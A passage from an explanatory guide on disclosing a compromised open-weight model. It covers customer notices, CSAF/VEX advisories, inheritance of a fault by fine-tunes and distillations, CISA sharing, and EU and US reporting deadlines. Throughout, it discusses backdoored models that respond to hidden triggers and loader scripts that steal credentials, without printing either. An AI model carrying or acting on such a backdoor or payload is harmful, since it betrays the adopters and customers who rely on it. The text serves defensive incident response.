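Suppose the firm had published fine-tune C, the code-review adapter, on Hugging Face. If the fault was a payload, the firm would have to warn the adapter's users. The adapter file itself may be harmless, but using it requires downloading the upstream model, so those users may have run the hostile July script.

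Hugging Face doesn't normally tell publishers who downloaded a model unless they required people to request access. The firm's best option is therefore to put a warning at the top of the model's page. It should remove the files but keep the page so that people can still see the warning. Deleting a file in a new commit leaves it available in older commits, so the firm should save a copy and then ask Hugging Face to block access to those commits too.

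The firm should notify the hub before the publisher, because the publisher may be the attacker, or an attacker may be reading the publisher's messages. It should contact the publisher using details found outside the repository. It should also write to the company whose public fine-tune went into the merge, since that company built on the same upstream model and may not have heard about the compromise.

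### What a notice contains

The firm can keep one internal record and write every notice from it. The record lists the affected revisions and digests, the exposure window, what the firm has confirmed, what it doesn't know, what the recipient should do, and when the next update will come. Each notice should describe the evidence. "A script in this revision sends passwords to an outside address" is safer than "the maker is malicious", because readers can check it and it remains true even if someone stole the maker's account.

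Suppose the September message arrives on Monday the 14th and an engineer finds the hostile code at five that afternoon. The firm's notices to customers might develop like this:

| | First notice, 14 September | Update, 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Every revision since July | The exact commits, with the digests of the changed scripts |
| Exposure window | Possibly since July | 12 August to 14 September |
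| Confirmed | The script runs hostile code when a server loads the model | The code collected passwords and keys |
| Unknown | Whether anyone has used them | Whether anyone copied customer records |
| What to do | Replace any key shared with the firm | Replace help-desk keys issued before 15 September |
| Next update | 16 September | 25 September |

The first notice covers the longest plausible window of exposure. Some customers may change their keys needlessly as a result, but a shorter window that had to be widened later would have left others believing for four days that they were safe. Hugging Face's July 2026 disclosure similarly separated what the company had found from what it was still assessing.

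The firm should send a partial notice rather than wait if the recipient can act on it now, especially if nobody else can. For example, only the customer can replace a key in its own system. If the firm has only an unconfirmed scanner flag, it should wait, because the recipient could do nothing useful with the notice. If the model has a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, the firm can still tell customers which outputs to check, such as code, payment details and summaries of contracts.

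### CSAF advisories and VEX statements

Large organizations receive too many security notices to read each one, so software publishers also issue them in formats that programs can process. One such format is the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard from OASIS Open. A CSAF advisory is structured text with three parts, which describe the document, list products and versions, and describe each fault and the products it affects. A firm can use CSAF's incident response template to report how an incident at another company affects the firm's own products.

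A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement is narrower, giving one product's status for one fault: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. An "affected" status must include a recommended action, and a "not affected" status must include a reason. Publishers can write VEX statements in CSAF or other formats, such as the bill-of-materials format CycloneDX.

A malicious model seldom has a CVE number, but CSAF also accepts an identifier from another tracking system, so the firm can use its own. The central part of an advisory about a backdoor could look like this:

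```json
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "ids": [{"system_name": "Example Firm", "text": "EF-2026-07"}],
  "notes": [{"category": "details",
    "text": "finetune-a was trained from upstream-march and may respond to the same trigger."}],
  "product_status": {
    "known_affected": ["upstream-march", "upstream-gguf"],
    "under_investigation": ["finetune-a", "laptop-model"]
  },
  "remediations": [{"category": "mitigation",
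    "details": "Stop using this model until further notice.",
    "product_ids": ["upstream-march", "upstream-gguf"]}]
}]
```

The file's product list links each short name to a repository, commit and set of digests. This works well for announcing that particular files are bad, because a customer's software can compare the digests with its own inventory. However, a tool that matches only CVE numbers will miss the advisory.

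### Expressing that a fine-tune inherits the fault

In the example, the fact that fine-tune A came from the upstream model appears only in a sentence written for people. CSAF's machine-readable links can show that one product is a component of another, or runs on it or alongside it, but none can show that one model was trained from another.

| Derivative | Nearest CSAF expression | Fit |
|---|---|---|
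| Quantized copy | Another version of the same product | Good enough |
| Adapter | Installed with the upstream model | Good, since it can't run alone |
| Full fine-tune | The upstream model as a component | Poor, since the original files are no longer there |
| Merge | Several models as components | Poor, for the same reason |
| Distilled model | None | None |

The standard reasons for a "not affected" status are a bigger problem. One is that the component isn't present, which is literally true of a distilled model. Another is that the vulnerable code isn't present, which is true of every behavioral backdoor. A tool that chose these reasons from a list of files could clear exactly the models the firm needs to test.

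The firm should mark untested derivatives "under investigation" and those on which the trigger works "affected". "Not affected" is defensible mainly for a model that doesn't descend from the bad revision, such as a fine-tune of an earlier revision shown to be clean. "Fixed" should mean a new version built on a clean base, not the old one with more training.

Other formats record ancestry better. CycloneDX can list a component's ancestors, and version 3 of SPDX, another bill-of-materials format, can link a component to the one it descends from. A customer's software could search such a list for descendants of the compromised model. But descent doesn't prove that the fault was passed on, as the distillation experiments showed, so the software should mark each descendant as under investigation and leave a person to decide whether it is affected.

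### CISA's playbook for sharing AI incidents

In the US, companies can share technical details through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) applies this to AI systems. The playbook is voluntary and does not cover fairness or ethics. CISA argues that the root causes of AI security problems are hard to identify, so partners should share information "early and often". Even incomplete reports help, because CISA can combine them and warn organizations unknown to any of the senders.

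The playbook's worked example is the PyTorch nightly compromise of December 2022. A useful first report of such a compromise would give the package's name and the dates it was available, explain how the installer chose the wrong source, and describe the disguised DNS lookups so that others could search for them. The sender wouldn't need to know who the attacker was or how many people had installed the package. The hypothetical firm could send a similar report about its loader script on the first evening. A trained-in backdoor gives others less to search for, so the firm would have to share the model's digests and a description of the behavior instead.

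Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely their information may be shared. RED limits it to the people who receive it, AMBER to those in their organizations and clients who need it, and GREEN to the wider security community, while CLEAR allows publication. A digest can usually be marked CLEAR, but a working trigger probably shouldn't be, at least at first.

Before the firm sends any notice, its lawyers should check what legal protection it has. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some kinds of liability, but JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that it expired on 1 October 2025 and that Congress extended it only to 30 January 2026. The lawyers need to confirm that a later extension covers the date the firm reports. A separate program can protect voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure.

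The questionnaire that CISA introduced on 9 November covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It describes the attacker's actions using ATT&CK, a catalog of attack techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). ATT&CK suits a payload, but for a backdoor the firm could add a term from ATLAS, MITRE's catalog for attacks on AI. The contact point at CISA may change, since in September the agency was setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

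### Legal deadlines

Most reporting laws depend on what was harmed and who was responsible for it, not on whether a model caused the harm.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, EU data protection law | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware. Affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Adopters responsible for the data. One that handles data for a client must tell the client without undue delay |
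| NIS2, EU cybersecurity law | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Adopters in listed sectors, including cloud and managed services, usually of medium size or larger |
| DORA, EU law for finance | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 after becoming aware, then two further reports | Adopters that are banks, insurers or other financial firms |
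| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours, then 72. Final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU, including adopters that ship a model inside one |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider of that system, which can be an adopter |
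| US SEC rule | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | 4 business days after that judgment, which it may not delay unreasonably | Publicly traded adopters |
| CIRCIA, US law for critical infrastructure | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | Nobody until the final rule takes effect |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier model developers only |
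| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | Large frontier developers only |

The GDPR deadline may change. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has proposed extending it from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Governments were still negotiating in May 2026, when the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a revised compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Adopters should plan for 72 hours unless the change becomes law.

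According to CMS, the same proposal would create a single place to report incidents under GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and two other EU laws. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects it to have limited benefit, because some duties would remain outside it and regulators in several countries could still pursue the same incident.

The AI Act's rule has already changed, though not in its wording. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to:

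- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A stolen password isn't on the list, though what a thief does with it might be.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 still starts on 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so the duty will probably apply to few systems before December 2027.

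The amendments also send some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. These reports concern systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms. An adopter that builds on somebody else's model would normally still report to the national authority. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office, which the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover.

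Mascellino reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule, sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting as of 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule proposed in April 2024 would have covered unauthorized access through a compromised supply chain, which describes a load-time payload well. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, so the final version may differ.

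The two state laws hardly concern adopters. California's applies to developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and training token, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, which is about 140 times below the threshold. Even the upstream model's maker would have nothing to report about it under that law.

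### The deadlines applied to the firm

Suppose the firm is a private US company with customers in the EU, including a bank. The firm hosts its software itself, which probably makes it a cloud provider under NIS2.

| Law | Load-time payload | Behavioral backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably, because the payload could read the customer database password | Only if the chatbot revealed or altered personal data |
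| NIS2 | Probably, starting with a warning within 24 hours | Possibly, if the tampering affected customers' data or disrupted the service |
| DORA | No, but the bank may have to report | No, but the bank may have to report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not for a purely hosted service | Same |
| EU AI Act | No, since neither product is a high-risk use | Same |
| SEC rule | No, since the firm isn't publicly traded | Same |
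| CIRCIA | No, since the rule isn't in force | Same |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No |

If the model carried a payload, the NIS2 warning could be due by five on Tuesday afternoon and the GDPR notification by five on Thursday. European data protection authorities consider an organization aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. The firm's lawyers might argue that the GDPR deadline runs only from when the logs show somebody using the stolen password. Waiting for that evidence is risky because the logs may never contain it. Reporting on Thursday with a list of unknowns is safer, and GDPR allows organizations to supply information in stages.

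A firm with no office in the EU can't deal with one lead authority and has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. An emergency shutdown can also require its own report, because the EU's detailed rules for cloud providers treat a complete outage of more than 30 minutes as significant. The firm should therefore check whether its customers buy the chatbot as a separate service.

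State breach laws may also apply to a payload. California and New York generally require companies to tell affected residents within 30 days if somebody has obtained certain kinds of unprotected personal data. The firm's contract with the bank may require notice within hours, because the bank has its own deadlines.

The firm may have no legal deadline for disclosing a backdoor, but it should still tell customers. Those who relied on corrupted answers may be unable to discover the problem themselves, whereas people whose accounts are misused by a thief often notice eventually. The notice should include the dates when the chatbot ran on the affected model so that customers can check their records.

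### The dispute over early disclosure

Early notification gives people a chance to protect themselves. As Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, put it, "one organization's detection is another's protection". The attacker already knows what is in the model files, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from other victims. Disclosing an ordinary software flaw is riskier, because many attackers may not know about it yet.

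Most scanner flags are false, and a mistaken warning can make hundreds of companies replace keys for nothing and ruin an innocent model maker's reputation. An attacker who reads the warning may rush to use stolen credentials or delete traces. Attackers have also used disclosure rules to pressure victims. In November 2023, the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink, one of its victims, hadn't reported the attack.

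Reporting to governments is controversial too. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act, arguing that a government store of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed the national response team that receives a report to delay sharing it in exceptional cases. The SEC rule also allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

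The firm can make a rough comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that the warning is right, $L$ the damage recipients could prevent by acting now instead of after the investigation, $a$ the extra damage an alerted attacker would do, and $f$ the cost of needless work if the warning is wrong. If $L$ is larger than $a$, an immediate notice is better on average when

$$p > \frac{f}{f + L - a}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 customers have shared keys with the firm and that replacing them would cost $500 per customer, or $20,000 in all. If stolen keys cause $2,000 of damage an hour, waiting two days costs $96,000. If alerting the attacker costs another $10,000 ($a$), the threshold is about 19 percent. A scanner flag with a 1.4 percent chance of being right is far below that threshold, while hostile code that an engineer has read is well above it. Revoking the firm's own exposed credentials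 first also seems worthwhile, since that takes little time and reduces $a$.

The hardest question about a behavioral backdoor is whether to publish its trigger. Other adopters need the trigger to test their derivatives of the model, but anyone who learns it can use it against every copy still running, so publication could create many more attackers. Withholding it favors large companies, whose contacts may tell them privately, while a small company that downloaded the same model may never hear of it.

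A reasonable compromise is for the firm to publish the digests and a description of the behavior immediately, which is enough for people to stop using the model. It can share the trigger, marked AMBER, with the hub and the adopters it can identify, and announce a date for publishing it, perhaps 30 days later. It should publish the trigger sooner if it leaks or somebody starts using it, because keeping it secret would no longer protect anyone.
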